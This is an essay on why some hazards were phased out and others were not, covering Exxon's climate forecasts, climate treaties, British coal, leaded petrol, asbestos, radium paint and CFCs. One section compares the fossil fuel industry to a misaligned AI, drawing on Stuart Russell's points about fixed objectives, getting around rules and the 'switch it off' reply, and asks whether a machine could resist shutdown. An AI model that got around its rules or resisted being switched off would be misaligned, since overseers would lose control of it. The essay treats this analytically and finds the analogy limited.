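In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared forecasts of global warming recorded by scientists at the American oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures later measured. Some forecasts were the company's own, and others came from outside research that its scientists had passed on to managers. Between 63 and 83 per cent of them proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average forecast was 0.2 °C of warming a decade, which is close to what happened. The company's scientists also rejected the idea that an ice age was coming, and expected the human influence on temperature to become detectable around 2000.

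The company's public statements were very different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". Exxon also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group of oil, coal, car and other companies that fought limits on emissions through the 1990s. The coalition's own scientific advisers told it in a 1995 draft that nobody could deny the basic science of the greenhouse effect.

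ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone and says its critics have picked sentences out of a normal scientific debate. In 2019 it won a fraud case in New York, though the case was about what it had told investors about its future costs, not its advertisements on climate science.

It is harder to say how much difference the campaign made. Exxon's forecasts were about as good as those of independent scientists because they relied on the same science, much of which was public. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told the US Senate in 1988 that warming had begun, and the UN's panel of climate scientists published its first report in 1990. More than half of all the CO2 ever released from fossil fuels has been emitted since then. Governments could have known about the danger, but politicians who already feared the cost of acting could point to the supposed doubt, and voters had less reason to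 punish delay. The campaign probably did most harm in the United States, where climate policy came to divide the parties. It cannot explain why China, where these advertisements did not run, built more coal power stations than any other country.

### The agreements

The 1992 climate treaty committed its members to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. The 2015 Paris Agreement aimed to hold warming well below 2 °C, and if possible to 1.5 °C, but it let each country choose its own contribution and included no penalty for missing it. The agreement does not mention fossil fuels. No UN climate summit decision named a fossil fuel until Glasgow in 2021, and that decision named only coal. India, with China's support, had "phase-out" changed to "phase-down" in the last hours of the summit.

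At the COP28 summit in Dubai in 2023, governments finally agreed on all three fuels. They called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", in a just and orderly way, to reach net zero emissions by 2050. More than a hundred countries had wanted a phase-out, but the wording they accepted sets no dates for individual countries or fuels and lets each country decide how to contribute. "Energy systems" arguably leaves out plastics and other uses of oil as a raw material, and another paragraph allows a role for "transitional fuels", which most readers take to mean natural gas.

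At COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai promise. Major oil producers were among those that opposed it. The summits decide by consensus, so a minority can block a sentence, and the main decision from Belém does not contain the words "fossil fuels". Governments did agree to seek to triple funding by 2035 to help poorer countries adapt to a warmer climate. More than 5,000 fossil fuel lobbyists attended the summits between 2021 and 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

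Brazil promised to draw up its own roadmap outside the formal negotiations. Colombia and the Netherlands called a separate conference on moving away from fossil fuels, to be held in April 2026 in Santa Marta, a Colombian city that exports coal. Reluctant countries can stay away, so the conference does not need their agreement, but it also cannot bind them. In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. The next UN summit is due in Turkey in November.

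### How Britain gave up coal power

Britain opened one of the world's first public coal-fired power stations in London in 1882. In 1990 coal still produced about two thirds of the country's electricity. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station, at Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, on 30 September 2024.

After the British government privatised the electricity industry in 1990, companies built gas-fired stations because they were cheap and quick to build and the North Sea supplied the fuel. By 2000 these stations had helped cut coal's share of electricity to about a third. Progress then stalled, and in 2012, when coal was cheap, its share was back to about 40 per cent. Over the next twelve years it fell to zero. European pollution rules made owners of old stations choose between expensive filters and closure, a British carbon tax from 2013 made coal more expensive than gas, and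 subsidies paid for offshore wind. Wind grew from about 5 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012 to about 30 per cent in 2024, while gas's share in 2024 was close to its 2012 level. Some stations switched to burning wood. Britain also used less electricity and imported more of it.

The government announced the end date for coal power in 2015, when the decline was well under way. By then hardly anyone mined coal in Britain, after decades of pit closures and a bitter strike in 1984 and 1985. The last deep mine shut in December 2015, and few workers or companies were left to fight for coal. Customers had no reason to object to the switch itself, because a kettle works just as well on wind power. Oil and gas are harder to replace in homes and cars because millions of households have to buy new equipment. Britain still gets about three quarters of its energy from fossil fuels.

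Other countries have made similar progress to Britain. CSIRO counts 40 economies that cut their fossil fuel emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while growing richer, compared with 22 in the decade before. But those 40 produce only 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions.

### Is the fossil fuel industry like a misaligned machine?

Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, thinks the fossil fuel industry has outwitted the rest of the human race. His main worry about AI is that engineers will give a system a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about, and that the system will sacrifice it. In a *Financial Times* column by John Thornhill, republished by the NZ Herald, he applied this to the fossil fuel industry, which he said people had set up to maximise profit. "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine," he said.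 In *Stuart Russell*, an episode of Lex Fridman's AI Podcast, he held corporations primarily responsible for the failure to tackle climate change.

He did not mention an off switch in either remark, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* he wrote that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common answer AI researchers give to such worries. Together, the two points make a fair challenge to that answer. Parliaments had the legal power to wind down the fossil fuel industry, and for more than thirty years they have not used it.

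The comparison fits some of the facts well. A company can replace people who stop serving its objective. In 2020 BP, the British oil company, planned to cut its oil and gas output by 40 per cent within ten years. It reduced the target in 2023 and dropped it in 2025 under pressure from investors who wanted higher returns. Companies also find ways around rules. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell gives the example of tax law. Governments have been writing it for thousands of years, and well-paid lawyers still get around it. He concludes that prohibitions will not contain a system whose aims conflict with ours.

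But the industry depends at every step on people who can refuse to cooperate. Its scientists can publish what they know, its staff can leave, and courts can order it to pay damages. When it fights a law, it has to persuade politicians and voters, who can ignore it. The owners of Britain's coal power stations also wanted to make money, and they closed the stations when taxes and pollution rules made coal a bad business. Russell himself mentions that makers of electrical goods worked together on safety standards because electrocutions from hair dryers would have harmed the whole trade. Oil companies have no such incentive, because filling a tank does not immediately injure the driver.

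The word "outwitted" also understates everyone else's responsibility. State-owned companies produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, so in many countries the government that could stop the industry also depends on it for income. Elsewhere, governments answer to voters who want cheap petrol. Russell seems to accept part of this. According to a World Socialist Movement summary of his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, he said it was silly to blame corporations when "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

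The fossil fuel case provides little evidence about whether a machine could stop people from switching it off. Governments noticed the danger, had the authority to act and knew where the equipment was, but most were unwilling to bear the cost, or to bear it before their rivals did. Companies that profited from the delay encouraged them to wait.

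## How were leaded petrol, asbestos and radium paint phased out?

The makers of leaded petrol, asbestos and radium paint also profited from them and disputed the danger. But no country now sells leaded petrol for cars, more than 70 countries have banned asbestos, and watchmakers stopped using radium decades ago. The phase-outs were slow. Radium paint stayed in use for more than 40 years after doctors first linked it to illness, and leaded petrol was used for almost a century.

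A government can ban a product even if people still want it. A product can also become obsolete because buyers prefer something else, and then hardly anyone would go back to it even if the law allowed. Often both happen, because a ban gives companies a reason to develop substitutes, and a good substitute makes a ban easier to pass.

### Why petrol contained lead

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes fuel and air before a spark lights them. Squeezing harder gets more power from each litre, but past a certain point some of the fuel ignites too early. This "knock" wastes power and can damage the engine. On 9 December 1921, a team under Thomas Midgley at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol prevented knock. A penny's worth was enough for a gallon, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the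 next year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive under the brand name Ethyl, which left out the word "lead".

Midgley wrote in 1922 that engineers had known for some time that alcohol and benzene also prevented knock. But a fuel blend needed 10 to 20 per cent alcohol to match a few grams of lead. Midgley calculated in 1923 that the company could earn about $36 million a year from lead if it captured a fifth of the petrol market. Kovarik argues that GM chose lead for the profit and then falsely told the public that it had no alternative. Some earlier historians had accepted GM's claim, but its internal memos often discuss rival fuels, which supports Kovarik's argument.

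### The deaths of 1924 and the Washington conference

The first serious warning about the additive came in October 1922, before it went on sale. The chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that it was "a serious menace to the public health", and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. When the head of the service asked about this, Midgley replied that the companies had given it serious thought but had done no experiments. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, and that by 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve anything the bureau published.

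Five of the 49 workers who made the lead additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died in late October 1924. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe lead poisoning. Newspapers found out that workers had also died at a GM site in Ohio and a DuPont chemical plant in New Jersey, though historians disagree about how many. Workers called the DuPont plant the "House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

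The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and one of the country's leading experts on lead, pointed out that the bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not build up.

The Public Health Service called both sides to a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, representing Ethyl, said that motor fuel was essential to civilisation and called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Company speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the companies should have to prove the additive harmless before selling it. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from that April in which he predicted that the poisoning would build up so slowly that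 nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Most of the health officials at the conference wanted proof of harm before supporting a ban.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee compared 252 men in two Ohio cities, including drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol for up to about two years and others who had not. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. Its estimate of how much lead the public would breathe relied partly on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Later measurements in the street showed far more lead than the committee had expected.

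The committee knew that two years was too short to study a slow poison. It warned that wider use might cause chronic disease and asked that Congress pay for further research. Congress never did, and Ethyl went back to selling its additive. By 1936, about nine in ten gallons of American petrol contained it.

### Kehoe and Patterson

Ethyl's medical director, Robert Kehoe, took over the research that the committee had wanted the government to do. For about forty years he and his colleagues dominated the study of lead's effects on health, and the lead industry paid for most of their work. Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead from food and water, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did adults no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. He said that ordinary people were far below that level.

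Some of Kehoe's argument was reasonable, since food does contain traces of lead and the body does excrete some of it. But he had no comparison group free of industrial lead, so he could not tell a natural level from one that was merely common.

The geochemist Clair Patterson found a way to distinguish natural lead from contamination while working out the age of the Earth. He had to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but he kept finding far too much because lead was getting in from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out, and realised that earlier scientists had mistaken contamination for natural lead. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, thought it foolish but recommended publishing it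 so that others could demolish it.

Kehoe and Patterson gave evidence to a US Senate committee in 1966. Kehoe said his research had settled the question. Patterson said health agencies should not be working with the industry to decide whether its product was dangerous. According to Kovarik, Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job. His later measurements of old and recent polar ice confirmed that most of the lead was recent contamination, so the levels Kehoe called "normal" were not natural. The measurements didn't show how much harm lead did at ordinary levels, so the argument continued.

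### How lead came out of petrol

The deadlock broke because carmakers adopted the catalytic converter to cut other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in carbon monoxide and other exhaust gases, and the best way to make them was a converter that passed the exhaust over metals such as platinum. Lead coats these metals and ruins them. GM, which had put lead into petrol but had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol. In January 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered that unleaded petrol be generally available by July 1974, in time for the new cars.

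With this rule alone, lead would have disappeared only as fast as old cars wore out, so EPA also wanted to cut the lead in petrol for existing cars, on health grounds. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, two of its youngest employees, drafted the rule to do this. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that a lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job, and that industry representatives told EPA's head that lead was an essential nutrient. Oil companies warned that as many as 50 refineries might close. In the end, one company closed a small, old refinery and gave the rule as its reason.

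Drivers were queuing for petrol in late 1973 because of an oil embargo, and senior officials thought that removing lead was politically impossible. But an environmental group had sued to make EPA decide, and the court gave the agency 30 days. EPA issued the rule on 6 December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. Ethyl sued and lost in 1976. Bridbord and Hanson think highly of the rule, which was their own work, but they are right that the converters could not have cleaned up the older cars.

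The industry had another chance to weaken the rules in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was looking for regulations to relax. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the politics of the phase-down, refiners dropped their opposition just as they were about to win. Many had already paid for equipment to make unleaded petrol and didn't want competitors to avoid the cost. The public also opposed weaker rules.

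Small refineries could not easily afford the new equipment, so in 1982 EPA let refineries trade permission to use lead. Suppose the limit is 1.10 grams a gallon and two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol. A modern refinery that uses 0.80 grams a gallon is 30 million grams under its limit, and can sell that allowance to an older one that needs 1.40 grams a gallon. Together they use the 220 million grams the limit allows, but the reduction happens where it is cheapest. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, found that the system saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Refineries could also save unused allowances for later, which encouraged them to cut lead early.

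In March 1985, EPA (1985) announced that the limit on lead in petrol would drop from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.50 that July and 0.10 in January 1986. On 1 January 1996, a law banned the little leaded petrol that was left for road vehicles. By then, few drivers had any reason to want it.

Refiners replaced lead mainly by processing crude oil differently so that the petrol resisted knock without it. They also used more of certain hydrocarbons, including benzene, and later more alcohol. Benzene causes cancer, and governments later had to limit it too.

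A national health survey found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. The share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 per cent between 1976–80 and 1999–2002, according to Bridbord and Hanson. Part of the decline came from other changes, as food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder and fewer homes had lead paint. But the close match between lead in blood and lead in petrol in the late 1970s is hard to explain without the cuts to leaded petrol.

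Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started a campaign with governments and companies, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. The campaign helped pay for refinery upgrades and tested people's blood to show the harm. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021). UNEP cites an estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, though such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about countries with few measurements.

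### The lead still in aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines still use leaded fuel, though jets don't. The United States has about 220,000 piston aircraft, and some of their engines need the knock resistance that lead provides. Pilots and regulators are cautious about changing the fuel because an engine failure is much more dangerous in the air than on a road. In October 2023, fifty years after its first health rule for cars, the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft fuel endangers the public.

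A 2024 law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to help end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, without making aircraft less safe to operate. Airports have to keep selling leaded fuel until a safe substitute is widely available. The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) lists three candidate fuels at different stages of approval. The agency doesn't yet know what the change will cost aircraft owners or whether the new fuels can be mixed safely, and it expects to update the plan in late 2027. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* that the agency's deputy administrator has called the schedule aggressive.

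Offering an unleaded fuel is not enough to end the use of leaded fuel. An airport owned by the city of San Diego sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years and just over 24 gallons of an unleaded one, according to AVweb's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*. The unleaded fuel, UL94, does not suit every aircraft, and owners who could use it did not have to switch.

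### Asbestos and the people who made it

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. The fibres don't burn, resist chemicals and are cheap. Builders put them in roofs, pipes and insulation, shipyards wrapped boilers in them, and carmakers used them in brakes. Some of these uses saved lives, because fires were a serious danger in ships, theatres and factories.

People who breathe in asbestos fibres can get scarred lungs (asbestosis), lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is nearly always fatal. These diseases usually take decades to appear, so a worker could feel well for twenty years, and a manager could truthfully say that few current staff were ill.

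Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. Few people acted on her report. In a 1930 study for the British government, Edward Merewether and Charles Price found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined. Parliament's 1931 rules required factories to control the dust but did not protect the builders and insulation workers who cut and fitted the finished products.

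In the United States, companies tried to keep the dangers of asbestos quiet. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the largest producer, Johns-Manville, that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they were. Brown agreed. The next year several companies funded animal research on condition that they could decide what to publish. Some of the mice developed tumours, and the companies had this finding removed from the published report. In 1949 Johns-Manville's medical director recommended not telling workers about early damage seen on their X-rays as long as they could still work.

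Independent research eventually made the danger hard to dispute. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Their employer tried to stop him publishing. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and his colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma in South Africa, mostly among people who had lived or worked near asbestos mines. Some had only played near the waste as children. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues reported on 632 insulation workers in and around New York. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with about seven expected deaths.

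### Lawsuits before the ban

Governments were still slow to act, and progress came through the American courts. Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas for more than thirty years, sued the manufacturers for not warning him. He died before the case ended, but in 1973 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in his favour. Tens of thousands of other workers then sued. In 1977 their lawyers obtained the Simpson letters, which made it hard for companies to claim they hadn't known.

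Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, facing about 16,500 lawsuits and expecting many more. It was still profitable and solvent, and critics accused it of using bankruptcy law to avoid its victims. The courts let it stay in business and made it finance a trust for people with asbestos disease. The trust soon ran short of money, and since the mid-1990s it has paid only a small fraction of the value of each claim. According to RAND, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States by 2002. These claims had cost companies and insurers about $70 billion, less than half of which reached the claimants.

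The lawsuits were a slow and wasteful way to compensate people, but they made asbestos much less attractive to sell. American consumption fell from about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to 55,000 in 1989, a drop of 93 per cent, according to the US Geological Survey. Limits on dust at work and a 1973 ban on most sprayed asbestos insulation also contributed. Builders switched to glass fibre and mineral wool, plastic pipes replaced many cement ones, and brake makers turned to other fibres and metals.

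All this happened before July 1989, when EPA announced a general ban that would have ended almost all remaining uses of asbestos in stages by 1997. Manufacturers challenged the ban, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had decided Borel's case, struck down most of it. The law at the time required EPA to choose the least burdensome way to reduce a risk, and the judges found that the agency had not properly considered milder measures. They also objected to the cost, which they put at $43 million to $76 million per life saved for asbestos-cement pipe. They added that EPA had not checked whether the substitutes were safe, and that worse brakes could kill people on the roads.

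The court's question about brakes was reasonable, but its ruling made it so hard to ban an existing chemical that EPA hardly tried for the next 25 years. The parts of the rule that survived covered new uses and a few products that had already disappeared from the market. American use of asbestos kept falling anyway, because buyers had alternatives and sellers feared lawsuits.

### The new American ban and the asbestos that remains

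Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 EPA banned the known remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported. The main user was the chlorine industry, where eight plants relied on asbestos filters. EPA gave most of them at least five years to convert, and some up to twelve.

The Trump administration said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but dropped the plan within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). The Fifth Circuit then resumed a case brought by industry groups, which think the rule goes too far, and by unions and health campaigners, who think it doesn't go far enough. In May 2026, the industry dropped one of its arguments because the companies affected were already complying. At the hearing on 1 June, the judges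 mainly asked whether any of the challengers had the right to sue, and appeared ready to side with EPA, according to Borst's *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (2026). The case was still undecided after the hearing.

Britain banned the last kinds of asbestos in 1999, and the whole European Union had done so by 2005. But the world still mines more than a million tonnes a year, about a quarter of the peak in the late 1970s. Russia produces roughly half, and much of the total goes into cheap roofing in Asia. WHO says that every type causes cancer. Producers say that people can use chrysotile safely if they control the dust, but a rule that works in a supervised factory gives little protection to someone sawing a roof sheet in a village. An international treaty on hazardous chemicals could require exporters to get the importing country's consent, but adding chrysotile to the treaty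 needs consensus, and a few countries have blocked it since 2006.

WHO estimates that exposure to asbestos at work causes more than 200,000 deaths a year. The diseases take so long to develop that many of those now dying breathed in the fibres before their country banned asbestos. In Britain, where asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year, the ban on sales did not remove what was already installed, so any building from before 2000 may contain it. A parliamentary committee suggested in 2022 that the government set a 40-year deadline for removing it from public and commercial buildings. The government refused, arguing that asbestos in good condition is safer left alone than disturbed. Careless removal does release fibres, but leaving asbestos in place is also risky, because buildings decay and builders drill into walls without checking.

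### The dial painters

Radium is a radioactive metal that Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898. Mixed with zinc sulphide, it makes a paint that glows all night without light or electricity. Soldiers in the First World War wanted watches they could read in the dark, and pilots wanted instruments they could see without a lamp. Factories in New Jersey, Connecticut and Illinois hired young women to paint the numbers on the dials. Supervisors taught them to shape the brush to a fine point with their lips, so they swallowed a little radium each time.

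The body treats radium much like calcium and stores it in bone, where it gives off radiation for the rest of a person's life. Some of the women who painted dials with radium paint lost their teeth, then parts of their jaws. Mollie Maggia, a dial painter in Orange, New Jersey, died in September 1922, and her doctor blamed syphilis. Two years later a New York dentist, Theodor Blum, described a patient with what he called "radium jaw".

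The women's employer, later called the US Radium Corporation, had a serious warning of its own by then. Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist who later also criticised the Bureau of Mines report on leaded petrol, inspected the factory in 1924 with his colleagues. They found radioactive dust everywhere, workers who glowed in the dark and abnormal blood in nearly everyone they tested, and they blamed the radium. The company withheld their report and told state officials that the report showed the workers were in good health. When Drinker learned of this, he published the report in 1925 despite a threat of legal action.

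The company preferred the opinion of Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who examined workers for it and said they were well. According to Rosner and Markowitz, Flinn also did research for Ethyl in the same period and privately admitted that he thought leaded petrol carried some hazard. Other doctors had a more honest reason for doubt, since many of them gave patients small amounts of radium as a tonic and found it hard to believe that even smaller amounts could kill.

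Harrison Martland, the chief medical examiner of the county that included Orange, settled most of the scientific question in 1925. He detected radon, the gas radium gives off as it decays, in the breath of living dial painters, and found radioactivity in the bones of those who had died. This was much stronger evidence than symptoms, because no other disease could leave radium in the skeleton. When doctors exhumed Mollie Maggia's body in 1927, her bones were radioactive too, and showed no sign of syphilis.

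### The settlement and the exposure limit

Grace Fryer, one of the dial painters, spent about two years looking for a lawyer who would take her case. She and four other women sued in 1927. New Jersey law required them to sue within two years of the injury, and the company said they were too late, although they had fallen ill only after leaving the factory. By early 1928 some of them could barely walk or raise a hand to take the oath. The court postponed the case until September, by which time some of them expected to be dead. Walter Lippmann attacked the delay in the *New York World*, and papers around the world took up the story.

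In June 1928 the company settled. Each woman received $10,000, a pension of $600 a year and her medical costs, and the company admitted no fault. The settlement set no legal precedent and didn't stop anyone from making radium paint. But it made the danger widely known, and most factories stopped letting workers put brushes in their mouths. Dial painters at another company, in Illinois, had to bring a separate case, which Catherine Donohue won in 1938, weeks before she died.

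The United States set its first official limit on radium in the body in 1941, when the Navy needed large numbers of luminous instruments and wanted to avoid another scandal. A committee that included the physicist Robley Evans looked at 27 people with measured radium levels. The seven with 1.2 micrograms or more had injuries, while the other twenty, with half a microgram or less, had none that doctors could find. The committee set the limit at 0.1 micrograms, a fifth of the highest level in the healthy group. Workers who tested above the limit had to change jobs.

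Twenty-seven people is a small sample for a disease that can take decades to appear, but the limit has held up well. Robert Rowland's 1994 review of the American radium studies covered 2,383 people with measured doses, and all 64 bone cancers occurred among the 264 with the highest doses. Extractor hoods, regular tests and keeping brushes out of mouths solved much of the problem, and factories went on using radium paint through the Second World War and for about two decades afterwards.

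### Why radium paint disappeared

The US government never banned radium paint while manufacturers were still using it. Until 2005, its nuclear regulator had authority over radioactive materials from reactors but not over radium, which occurs naturally. States had their own rules, and some other countries restricted radium in watches during the 1960s, but by then manufacturers were already switching to a better alternative.

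The main replacements for radium were tritium and promethium, which reactors produced cheaply after the war. Tritium's radiation is so weak that the glass of a watch stops it. It was easier to handle than radium and cost less to use safely. American watchmakers had largely stopped using radium by about 1970, and an Illinois factory that still handled luminous paint closed in 1978. In the 1990s a Japanese company developed a non-radioactive paint that glows for hours after a short time in the light. Small electric lights and digital displays have since replaced luminous numbers in many uses.

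Radium paint became obsolete partly because people knew it was dangerous. The lawsuits and the exposure limit added to the cost of working with radium, and watchmakers could advertise the new paints as safer. But nobody had to force the last customers to give it up, because they wanted to read the time at night and didn't much care what made the numbers glow. There was no black market in radium watches, and the industry had little reason to defend radium once it could switch to another paint.

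Most old radium dials no longer glow because the zinc sulphide in the paint wears out within years or decades, but half of the radium takes about 1,600 years to decay. Collectors still trade the watches, and repairers who open them have to be careful of the dust. American authorities spent years removing contaminated soil from around the old factory in Orange. At Dalgety Bay in Scotland, the military burned and buried aircraft instruments after the Second World War. Radioactive particles kept turning up on the beach there, and the clean-up finished only in 2023.

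## What separated the hazards that were stopped from those that were not?

Radium paint killed far fewer people than drugs or coal smoke kill in an ordinary year. Yet watchmakers gave it up, while cocaine production is at a record and fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. So the size of the danger does not explain which hazards societies stop. Better clues are who made each product, who suffered from it, and what its users could use instead.

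### Six conditions

The cases suggest six conditions that make a hazard easier to stop.

| | Cocaine | Fossil fuels | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Radium paint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitute at tolerable cost | Not for most users | For electricity, less so for ships, steel and fertiliser | Yes | Yes, for most uses | Yes |
| Few producers | No | No, and many are state-owned | Yes | Few mines, many manufacturers | Yes |
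| Visible, traceable harm | Yes, mostly to users | Visible, but hard to trace to one company | Only with blood tests | Yes, after decades | Yes |
| Victims who can sue or vote | Users have little influence | Many are unborn or live abroad | Parents could vote | Workers sued | Workers sued |
| Producers who can profit from the replacement | No | Some | Refiners could, Ethyl could not | Some | Yes |
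| Enforcement without every user's consent | No | Yes | Yes | For new products only | Yes |
| First serious warning | By 1912 | 1965 | 1922 | 1898 | 1924 |
| Effective end | None | None | 1986 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | 1999 in Britain, none worldwide | About 1970 in the United States |
| Years between | 114 so far | 61 so far | 64 and 99 | 101 | About 46 |

The dates are partly a matter of judgment. The count for cocaine starts with the first international drug treaty, and the count for fossil fuels starts when President Lyndon Johnson's scientific advisers warned about carbon dioxide. An "effective end" means nearly all use had stopped, even if the law still allowed a little.

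Every successful phase-out had a substitute that most users accepted, so this is the best candidate for a necessary condition. But a substitute was not enough by itself. General Motors had little to gain from using alcohol instead of lead because, as Changing Lanes' *REPOST* (2024) points out, anyone could distil alcohol from grain and nobody could patent it.

Traceable harm mattered most where victims went to court. Doctors could find radium in a dial painter's bones, and asbestos is almost the only common cause of mesothelioma, so sick workers could identify the product that had injured them. By contrast, nobody can trace a particular flood to one oil company's carbon dioxide.

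Easy enforcement helps a government that has already decided to act. A ban on fossil fuels would be easy to enforce, but they are still in use because a government that closed the wells would have to answer to drivers.

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing two drugs, or two fossil fuels, where one was stopped and the other was not. In the 1980s, the same American agency largely ended the trade in methaqualone but failed to stop cocaine. Britain gave up coal power but not petrol. In each pair the country and period were much the same, but the product that was stopped had fewer producers, an easier substitute, or both.

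Even the fastest phase-out in the table took about 46 years. Most of the delay usually came before anyone made a firm decision. For example, the American health rule on leaded petrol came in 1973, 51 years after the first warning, but removing nearly all the lead took only another 13 years.

### A test on CFCs

The list of conditions was not based on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), so they can serve as a test of it. Thomas Midgley, who discovered the lead additive for petrol, also led the team that developed CFCs in 1928. They replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators, and companies later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents.

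In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, opened for signature in 1987 and took effect in 1989, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Governments tightened it several times. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, 22 years after the warning, and developing countries had until 2010. This was much quicker than any phase-out in the table.

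Few companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies could profit from a replacement, although the Rapid Transition Alliance recounts that they opposed any regulation at first. DuPont accepted an international limit before the treaty, but in early March 1988 its chairman still told three US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

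It is less clear whether CFCs had a substitute. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, and it backed regulation because it had this technology. According to MIT Technology Review, the treaty created the market, and DuPont then spent $500 million over a few years developing substitutes. Both accounts can be right. DuPont's early research showed that a replacement was possible, and the treaty made it worth paying for. The condition in the table therefore looks too strict, since a government can act before a substitute is on sale if companies already know roughly how to make one.

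CFCs fit the two conditions about victims less well. A British team reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which gave voters something to picture, but the negotiators still lacked firm proof that CFCs had caused it. No one with skin cancer could trace the disease to a factory, so lawsuits had almost no effect. Voters and shoppers had more influence. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans in the 1970s, and the US government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978.

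Enforcement was fairly easy because governments only had to control a small number of factories. They did not need the consent of refrigerator owners, whose next refrigerators kept food just as cold.

### How the treaty dealt with countries that might stay out

As with fossil fuels, a country that gave up CFCs while others kept making them would have paid for a benefit that everyone shared. The negotiators therefore had to decide what to limit and how to treat countries that did not join the agreement.

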